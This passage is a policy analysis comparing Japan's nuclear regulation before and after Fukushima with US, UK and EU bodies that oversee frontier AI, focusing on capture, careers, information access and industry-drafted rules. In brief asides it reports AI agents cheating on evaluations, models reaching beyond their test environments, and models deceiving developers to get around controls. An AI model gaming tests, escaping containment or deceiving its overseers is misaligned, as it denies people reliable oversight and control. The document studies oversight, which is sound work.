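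A public promise of absolute safety had a similar effect. In 2006 the NSC began to revise its guidelines for protecting residents in a nuclear emergency, to bring them into line with new international standards. It worried that residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe would ask why they needed more protection, and would also become concerned about a plan to burn plutonium in reactors. It had not finished the revision when the accident happened. According to the think tank's first inquiry, the authorities also avoided evacuation drills for fear of alarming people. Communities that took the risk seriously might have refused to host reactors.

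These explanations are compatible with capture. The power companies cited the threat of lawsuits when they lobbied, and they helped spread the promise of safety. But the explanations also suggest that NISA might have behaved much the same even if the companies had never lobbied it, because METI had its own reasons to avoid bad news.

If NISA was lenient mainly because it was inside METI, the NSC, which was outside, should have been stricter. It was in some ways, issuing tougher earthquake guidelines in 2006. But it also left severe-accident measures to the operators and delayed the emergency guidelines to avoid alarming residents. It still wanted to protect nuclear power, even though it was outside the ministry that promoted it. The NSC was only an advisory body, however, so its record does not show what a regulator with real powers would have done outside METI.

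The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in his introduction that the disaster was "Made in Japan" and blamed national habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority. If he was right, other countries could learn little from the case. But *Lessons From Fukushima* notes that the Japanese version of his message was vaguer and did not directly mention culture as a factor. National habits also cannot explain why some of TEPCO's own engineers pressed for better defences while its executives delayed them.

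It is reasonable to say that the industry at least partly captured the regulators' work on severe accidents. The dual mandate and the lack of legal powers explain the delay over earthquakes better than capture does. NISA's attitude to a loss of electrical power seems to reflect a belief it shared with the companies, and it failed on tsunamis partly because TEPCO had withheld information.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

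The government abolished NISA and the NSC in September 2012 and replaced them with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The new regulator is attached to the Ministry of the Environment, but the environment minister cannot give it orders. Five commissioners run it. The chair has a fixed five-year term, and the government can dismiss the chair only on narrow grounds.

The LDP did much to make the NRA independent. The DPJ government's original bill would have created an agency inside the environment ministry. The LDP and its ally Komeito, then in opposition, proposed a commission with independent powers instead, and the final law largely followed their plan. An opposition party has good reason to want regulators that the government cannot control. The LDP returned to office within months of the NRA's creation and then had to deal with the regulator itself.

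The law also gave the NRA powers that NISA had lacked. The NRA can require an existing plant to meet new standards, a process known as backfitting, and can shut down a plant that does not comply. Operators must prepare for severe accidents, including those in which a natural disaster knocks out several safety systems at once. The law limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20 years.

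The Diet's commission had recommended a strict rule against staff returning to the ministries they came from. An official who expects to go back to METI might not want to make enemies there by closing reactors. The law bars the NRA's staff from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power, but it allowed exceptions for the first five years. It also doesn't stop officials from moving from those ministries to the NRA. Most of the NRA's first employees had worked at NISA, and in 2022 former METI officials held the three most senior posts on its staff.

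The NRA also started small, with about 500 employees according to *Lessons From Fukushima*, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 3,000 for roughly twice as many reactors.

### Strict rules and unhappy operators

The NRA used its new powers after research it commissioned showed that an ancient eruption of the volcano Daisen had produced more ash than earlier safety reviews had assumed. It told the operator of the Takahama, Ohi and Mihama plants to apply for new reviews, although all three had already passed. It did not make them stop running in the meantime, because it judged that the danger was not immediate. NISA could only have asked the company to investigate.

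The NRA was also firm about deadlines. Operators had five years to build backup control facilities from which they could cool a reactor after a terrorist attack. As the deadline approached, many asked for more time. The NRA refused, and in 2020 Units 1 and 2 of the Sendai plant had to shut down because their facilities were not ready. Eiji Hiraoka, a former deputy head of NISA, told Funabashi's commission that the power companies still seemed to believe a regulator would give in if they lobbied it enough. He thought the NRA had feared a repeat of the delays over earthquake checks.

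Some of the new regulator's strictness may have done little for safety. A TEPCO executive complained that inspectors wanted emergency vehicles chained down to stop an earthquake from tipping them over, even though workers would lose time removing the chains in an emergency. In the United States, regulators usually have to show that the benefits of a plant modification beyond adequate protection justify its cost, but Japan has no such requirement. Funabashi's commission also warned that operators treated the standards like homework and did only what they needed to pass. Their risk assessments for restarted plants still left out some of what had happened at Fukushima, such as an earthquake and tsunami striking together.

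The NRA's strictness is better evidence that it is independent than that it keeps reactors safe. A company that complains about its regulator has probably not captured it, but the regulator may still be spending its time on the wrong things.

### Refusals, restarts and political pressure

Governments of both parties wanted to restart reactors. In July 2012, before the NRA existed, the DPJ prime minister Yoshihiko Noda restarted a reactor at Ohi because of concerns about energy supply, as Scientific American reported. The LDP governments that followed wanted many more restarts. Yet only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted by the end of 2025. The NRA's slow reviews were one reason, but courts and local governments also held up restarts, and companies decided to scrap many old reactors instead of upgrading them.

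The NRA rejected a reactor for the first time in November 2024, after finding that the Japan Atomic Power Company had not ruled out an active fault beneath Unit 2 of its Tsuruga plant. The decision showed that the NRA was willing to reject a reactor, but this case was easier than most because the rules do not allow important safety structures above an active fault and the company had damaged its credibility by altering geological data.

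TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant was a harder test because it is the largest nuclear plant in the world and the government badly wanted it running. The NRA approved two of its reactors in 2017. In 2021 it effectively banned TEPCO from operating the plant, after finding broken intruder detectors and learning that an employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card. It lifted the ban at the end of 2023. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted Unit 6, the first reactor it had restarted since the accident.

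That same month, a scandal showed that the NRA, though independent of METI, still depended on the companies for information. Chubu Electric admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data improperly for its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, possibly making the expected shaking look weaker. The NRA halted its review and sent inspectors to the company, a much tougher response than TEPCO had faced from NISA. But the NRA had learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2025, after its own reviewers had broadly accepted the company's estimate of the shaking.

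Political pressure was more effective at changing the law than at influencing decisions about individual plants. In 2022 the government of Fumio Kishida decided that reactors should be allowed to run for more than 60 years. NRA staff met METI officials several times to discuss the change before the commissioners took it up in public. In February 2023 the commissioners voted four to one to approve a new system of checks on ageing reactors. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change was not based on any new scientific finding and would not make reactors safer. The Diet then moved the limit on a reactor's life into a law that METI administers, and let companies exclude from the limit years when a reactor was idle for reasons such as a safety review.

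The change left the NRA with the power to close an ageing reactor that fails its safety checks. But it fits the pattern in competition policy, where the LDP decided what the law would say and officials had more freedom in applying it. The government can remove a rule it dislikes even when the regulator judges each plant independently.

### What the before-and-after comparison can prove

The NRA has clearly been stricter than NISA, but it is much harder to show that moving the regulator out of METI was the cause, because too much else changed at the same time. The regulator gained new powers and new leaders, and the public had turned against nuclear power. Almost every reactor was soon idle, so companies needed the NRA's permission before they could earn money from them again. George Apostolakis, a former US nuclear regulator, told Funabashi's commission that the rules were so strict because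 the NRA had to show a hostile public that it was independent. The same difficulty arises with bank supervision, which left the Ministry of Finance during a banking crisis.

Some of these influences can be partly separated. The volcanic ash decision depended on the power to order backfits. If the government had moved NISA out of METI without giving it that power, NISA would still have been asking companies to improve their plants voluntarily. Hiring different people cannot be the main reason for the stricter approach, because so many of the new regulator's staff came from NISA.

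Public anger about Fukushima is harder to rule out as the reason for the NRA's strictness, but if it were the only reason, the NRA should have become more lenient as the anger faded. In February 2023 an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found more people in favour of restarts than against them, for the first time since the accident. Yet the NRA rejected the Tsuruga reactor the following year and halted the Hamaoka review in 2026. This suggests that the NRA's new powers and independence had a lasting effect, although both companies had handled their data so badly that even a fairly lenient regulator might have acted.

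A better test would be a country that separated nuclear regulation from promotion without having a disaster first. The United States did this in 1975, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found evidence that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. The split had removed the dual mandate but kept many of the same people and habits, and before Three Mile Island no accident had forced them to change.

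## AI oversight bodies: position in government, staff and access to information

Japan waited until after a disaster to move nuclear safety regulation out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The main American and British bodies that test frontier AI models are still inside departments that promote AI. They also recruit from the companies whose models they test and get most of their information about unreleased models from those companies. These arrangements resemble Japan's, but AI specialists move between government and industry in a very different way from *amakudari*, and the testing bodies depend on companies for information even more than NISA did.

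### The bodies at the end of 2026

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Department of Commerce that tested models that companies agreed to share. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the name CAISI is still common.

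CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would pay for about 50 employees at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, just under $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

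NIST's CAISSI can't stop a release or make a company hand over a model. Its mandate is to test models under voluntary agreements and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), but access is voluntary and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

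On 4 October 2026, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a committee of senior officials. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

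The SI Force's first concrete result was a timetable. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had signed a safety accord with the White House in September that contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists their new commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

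The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its annual budget is about $80 million, if CAISI's is an eighth of that. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It has no legal power over developers and can access their unreleased models only if they agree.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, have experts evaluate a model, and ask for access to the model's source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on matters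 other than the safety of frontier models.

| Body | Parent | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | None | Voluntary |
| SI Force | White House | None; relies on pledges | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Information, evaluation, withdrawal, fines | The Commission can require it |

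The US government has powers over AI companies beyond voluntary oversight. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. The department lifted the ban by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of American press reports, adds that CAISI was not central to the affair.

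After the ban, a developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. As with administrative guidance in Japan, outsiders can't easily tell what officials asked for or why they were satisfied.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had three serious AI proposals pending in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

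The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated in June. The draft would have written CAISI into law and let the Commerce Secretary appoint its director (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). CAISI would have licensed the private auditors who checked developers. The draft covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in state laws, left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

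Seven weeks after the draft appeared, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. The July version had sponsors from both parties, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would have required risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Trahan has since revised the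 bill. The new version contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Both FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that examine models on the regulator's behalf.

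The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use and before public release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gained new capabilities and require human oversight of their development. The secretary's power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

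Any of these bills would make the regulator more useful and more worth influencing. CAISI can't currently block a release, so its silence about a problem has limited value to a company. If its approval decided whether a model could go on sale, a favourable report could be worth billions of dollars. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the firm would have much more to gain from collusion. Nobody has shown that developers captured a nearly powerless office, but that is little evidence of how a powerful one would fare.

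The choice of who does the testing creates a different risk. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and called instead for a competitive market of independent verifiers. Competition may encourage better tests, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Ball's plan for private certification carries the same risk. So do the external auditors due by 31 December, because the companies are hiring them.

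The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for government testers on practical grounds. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so officials could perhaps assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. But the paper also warns that a testing requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A budget of $10 million a year would not pay for much of that capacity.

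### Position: promotion and testing in one office

The Commerce Department's job includes helping American AI companies sell abroad. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* places the department at the centre of the administration's plans for AI trade, exports and international standards. METI had the same combination of roles in nuclear power, which it both promoted and regulated.

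The United States combines promotion and oversight more closely in AI than Japan did in nuclear power. NISA was responsible for safety, while officials elsewhere in METI promoted nuclear power. CAISI has both tasks. Its mandate makes it the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government and the tester of the industry's models. It is also supposed to guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The EU AI Office is the main foreign body that can compel American developers to act, so CAISI's job may include arguing against a stricter regulator.

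The two tasks do not always conflict. A foreign buyer may be more willing to use an American model that a credible government office has tested, and a serious accident would hurt exports. But METI could have reasoned the same way about nuclear power. Its officials had every reason to prevent a meltdown, but accidents are rare and preventing them costs money every year.

CAISI also increasingly answers to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's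 staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Some observers think moving CAISI closer to the president could give it more prominence and money. It might need both, because Syzov notes that CAISI was missing from the list of agencies in a new federal programme on software vulnerabilities in July. But the White House has also promised to maintain American leadership in AI, so the move would not separate testing from promoting the industry. It would also make political control easier, and the tests could become harsher or gentler depending on which company the president favoured.

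The British institute is in a similar position, because its department is also responsible for the government's plan to expand the use of AI. When the department replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on AI in public services.

The European Commission also funds and promotes AI. But much of its promotional work aims to help European companies, while most of the frontier developers it regulates are American. A strict decision against OpenAI would not hurt the industry the Commission is trying to build. The danger of leniency is greater with a European developer such as France's Mistral.

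Oversight bodies in Washington and London are therefore tied to departments that promote the industry, while the tie in Brussels is weaker. All three American bills would keep this tie, since they put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Moving the regulator elsewhere might help, but Japan's experience is a reason not to expect too much from a move alone. Its Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI and still tried to protect nuclear power's reputation.

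### Careers: movement in both directions

A Japanese official typically left the ministry once, late in his career, for a post the ministry had found for him. AI specialists move earlier in their careers and find their own posts, and many of the best-known moves have been from companies into government.

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK institute | 2023 |
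| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK institute | 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | A research nonprofit; OpenAI until 2021 | US institute, as head of AI safety | April 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US institute, as its first director | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister until 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | CAISI, as director | April 2026, for less than a week |

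Sunak's case is the closest to *amakudari*. He created the British institute as prime minister and later took posts at two companies with an interest in its work. But he said he would give the pay to charity, and there is no sign that anyone in government arranged the posts or that he favoured the companies in the hope of being hired.

Members of the SI Force and officials who work with it have ties to technology investors and suppliers. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Kratsios worked at Scale AI, which supplies developers with training data, before he returned to government in 2025. Their careers may matter more than those of CAISI's testers, because senior officials decide what happens to the test results.

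Pay gives officials a strong reason to leave. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would manage the risk of severe harm from its models, at $555,000 a year plus shares. The salary alone is nearly three times the ceiling on the ordinary federal pay scale. The British institute can pay some specialists more than most civil servants earn, but the highest salary it has advertised is about £145,000. An AI official who hopes for a job at a developer probably has much more to gain than a typical Japanese official did.

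Trading leniency for a later job is harder to organise in AI oversight than it was in Japan, because no AI oversight body holds companies to promises of future jobs, as Japanese ministries could. A tester who is lenient with a company therefore has no assurance of a reward. Several developers also compete for the same small group of experts, so a tester who offends one can apply to another.

Being strict might help an AI tester's career. A 2014 study by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector at times of intense enforcement. This suggests that banks hire regulators more for their understanding of difficult rules than as a reward for leniency. The study does not rule out favours in individual cases, and AI developers may have less need for such expertise because they face few binding rules so far.

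Regulators recruited from an AI developer may still share its view of which risks matter. Japan's nuclear regulator may have adopted the industry's view in a similar way, by relying on industry experts. Former employees may also own shares in the developer, which could be worth far more than a government salary. American law generally bars officials from decisions that affect companies they own shares in, but an expert who had to stay out of every decision about a leading developer would be of limited use.

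People sometimes leave AI companies because they are worried about safety, and they may test their former employer's models more severely as a result. A testing office would also probably struggle to find people who have built frontier models anywhere else.

Experience at a developer can also be a liability. *The Washington Post* reported, in Syzov's summary, that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, came from government science rather than an AI company and had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Raman would take over, but in November the Associated Press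 still described CAISI as having no permanent leader, with the head of NIST acting as director.

This turnover makes a Japanese-style exchange less likely, because nobody stays long enough to make a bargain and keep it, but it also weakens CAISI. CAISI has changed leaders even more often than MOF's bank inspection department did.

### Information: what a tester can learn alone

CAISI can find out more about a model without the company's help if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone with enough computing power can then run and test it. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the company released the weights in June 2026. CAISI can also pay to use a closed model once it is on sale, but would normally have to test it with the company's safeguards switched on.

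CAISI can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. It also can't see on its own how the developer trained the model, what went wrong during training, or how the developer uses it internally. Because the best American models have closed weights, CAISI can investigate them less independently than the many Chinese models with open weights. This bias would suit an office with a duty to promote American technology, even if nobody planned it.

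The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration depends less on carmakers than CAISI does on AI developers. It crash-tests cars and publishes the results, and it can buy the cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't easily send it a specially prepared one. A developer that gives CAISI early access to a model might, in principle, provide a version that differs from the one it later releases.

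In some ways, AI testers are less able than NISA was to gather their own evidence. NISA could have ordered its own tsunami study instead of waiting for TEPCO's, but an AI office can't build its own copy of an unreleased frontier model because training one costs far more than the office's entire budget.

Once testers have access to a model, they can observe what it does, whereas NISA could not observe the tsunami its rules were meant to guard against before it struck. This advantage depends on testers having enough time and skill. Test results may also mislead, and CAISI's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

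The Commission's power to demand access should reduce the EU AI Office's dependence on goodwill but won't end it, because an official has to know that a document or internal test exists before asking for it. Even Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority needed a whistleblower to learn of the data problem at Hamaoka.

AI oversight bodies most resemble Japan's iron triangle in their dependence on companies for information. Even if a company answers every question honestly, the government may not learn of a danger it didn't ask about.

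### Evidence from resident inspectors

The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies would see much more than CAISI does now. Regulators of American banks and nuclear plants have also posted staff inside firms for decades, with mixed results.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and limits how long they can stay at one site, normally to seven years. The inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not prevent a serious near miss, discovered in March 2002 when workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The inspectors had failed to recognise the signs. But the clearest leniency came from commission officials who worked elsewhere. They had let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which they first wanted it shut for inspection, and the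 commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

Placing examiners on site doesn't guarantee that a regulator gets good information. The regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from the examiners, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on breaches of risk limits that appeared in the bank's own reports. Withholding the information was information capture or simple concealment, while the failure to follow up was closer to the deference that Beim found among supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

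These famous failures are a poor guide to how inspectors usually perform. Broader comparisons suggest that supervising from a distance is worse. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that when the same regulator of national banks closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and ran a higher risk of failure than similar banks in the same area. If nearby supervisors had mainly been protecting the banks, closing the offices should have made the banks more careful.

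John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found something similar in a natural experiment. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff left rather than move. Examinations became less frequent, and the institutions took more risks and failed more often than those elsewhere. The office lost experienced staff as well as supervising less closely, so the study is strong evidence that a regulator without enough expertise also fails. NISA and MOF's inspection department, which both had too few specialists, are further examples.

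How lenient inspectors are can depend on who employs them. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors were about twice as likely as state supervisors to lower a bank's rating. The state supervisors seemed more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy and had fewer resources. There was little sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the difference. This is a concern for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, because officials who worry about the industry's success may be lenient even if they have no prospect of working in it.

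None of this evidence applies neatly to AI. Working in a field office in the same city as a bank is different from working inside the bank. Bank examiners can also learn from decades of failures, while AI evaluators have few agreed measures of danger. And with so few frontier developers, evaluators who rotated among them would soon know every company's secrets. That would make the evaluators very attractive to hire, so companies might object to the rotation.

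Still, the evidence favours putting evaluators inside companies over keeping them out, provided that someone outside reviews their work. A separate group in the regulator could repeat some of their tests and decide whether to approve a model, so that evaluators would not have to turn down people they see every day. This group would probably need protection too, since in the Davis-Besse case officials far from the plant gave in to concern about the company's costs.

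### Distortion or only the opportunity for it

AI oversight bodies' position in government, their staff's careers and their access to information give companies many opportunities to influence them. There is much less evidence that companies have distorted a particular test or decision.

The June executive order may be an example of capture. Under the order, the government asks for about a month of access before a model's release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Companies would be expected to like the change. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, one would also have to show that companies brought it about and that the public needed the longer period. A month might be enough for a well-staffed tester, and a longer wait would delay defenders who can use the same models to find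 and repair flaws in software. But a small office could probably have made good use of the other two months.

CAISI's decision to stop publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed is more worrying. Members of Congress were asking about it by August 2026, and critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. The public has lost information, but nobody has shown that companies asked for this. OpenAI was urging policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that the industry pressured CAISI to stop publishing. A company could still want CAISI to be well funded but keep its findings private. The departures of staff and leaders, or orders from the White House, could explain the lack of reports equally well.

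Other events count against a general pattern of favours. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June, and it removed a CAISI director for having worked at an AI developer. Both events look more like political control than an effort to please AI companies or trade jobs for their support. However, Anthropic's rivals may have benefited, and favouring some companies over others can also distort regulation.

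The record up to December 2026 shows that CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, is weak, unstable and increasingly political, but it does not show that the industry has captured it. The most convincing evidence of capture would be a case in which CAISI found a specific danger in an unreleased model and dropped or softened the finding after the developer objected. Outsiders would probably not know if this had happened, because CAISI tests models under private agreements and no longer publishes the results.

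## Who drafts the rules for frontier AI

Companies can influence oversight by helping to write the standards that testers will apply to their models. In 2026, AI executives drafted a safety pledge, a bill and a plan for a new regulator in the United States. The European Union had already given a similar drafting job to independent experts, although companies had considerable influence on the result.

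### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was its main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner a week earlier. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg talked there with House Speaker Mike Johnson and later discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch, and Huang helped win them over. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

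The accord calls for four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this clause to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments.

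The accord deals with a real danger, but it leaves each company to decide how strict its controls should be. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves.

Neither Meta nor the White House appears to have published the earlier drafts, so outsiders can't tell what officials added or what other companies removed. The main change since the signing is the timetable for hiring auditors and setting internal standards. The timetable also came out of a meeting between the companies and the administration, as Stan reported in December.

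Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) saw the accord as a largely positive step towards self-regulation, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

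The signatories and the administration disagreed about the pact's purpose. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

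Whether the accord is an example of capture depends on what would have happened without it. Trump opposed new federal legislation, so the alternative may have been no national standard, in which case the public gained a little. The public would have lost if the accord had persuaded Congress that binding rules were unnecessary, but three serious bills were pending two months later.

### Anthropic's draft bill

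Anthropic wrote a federal AI bill and circulated it to members of Congress as a discussion draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds the draft much weaker than the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July.

Both proposals would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's draft, however, the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

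Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm the public might suffer if the model stayed in use. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model than it is now. Hashim did find that the bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security, on models that escape containment and on the use of AI to automate AI research.

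Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within days that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Critics could object to particular clauses because they had the text. Nobody outside the negotiations had the text of the White House accord until Trump posted it.

Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's wish to protect itself from an unpredictable administration, which had forced the company to withdraw two models in June. This is a plausible reason for wanting a court to review the department's decisions, but a much weaker one for letting evaluators certify themselves. Court review could also protect the public if an administration used safety rules to punish a company it disliked.

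None of the three bills pending in December followed the approach to state laws in Anthropic's draft. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was closer to the draft on safety standards, because the act sets no binding ones. But a later bill's resemblance to a company's draft does not show that the draft led to the bill.

### Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in which a board of independent technical experts would review AI models. The federal government would oversee the body, and the AI industry would pay for its staff and computing. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

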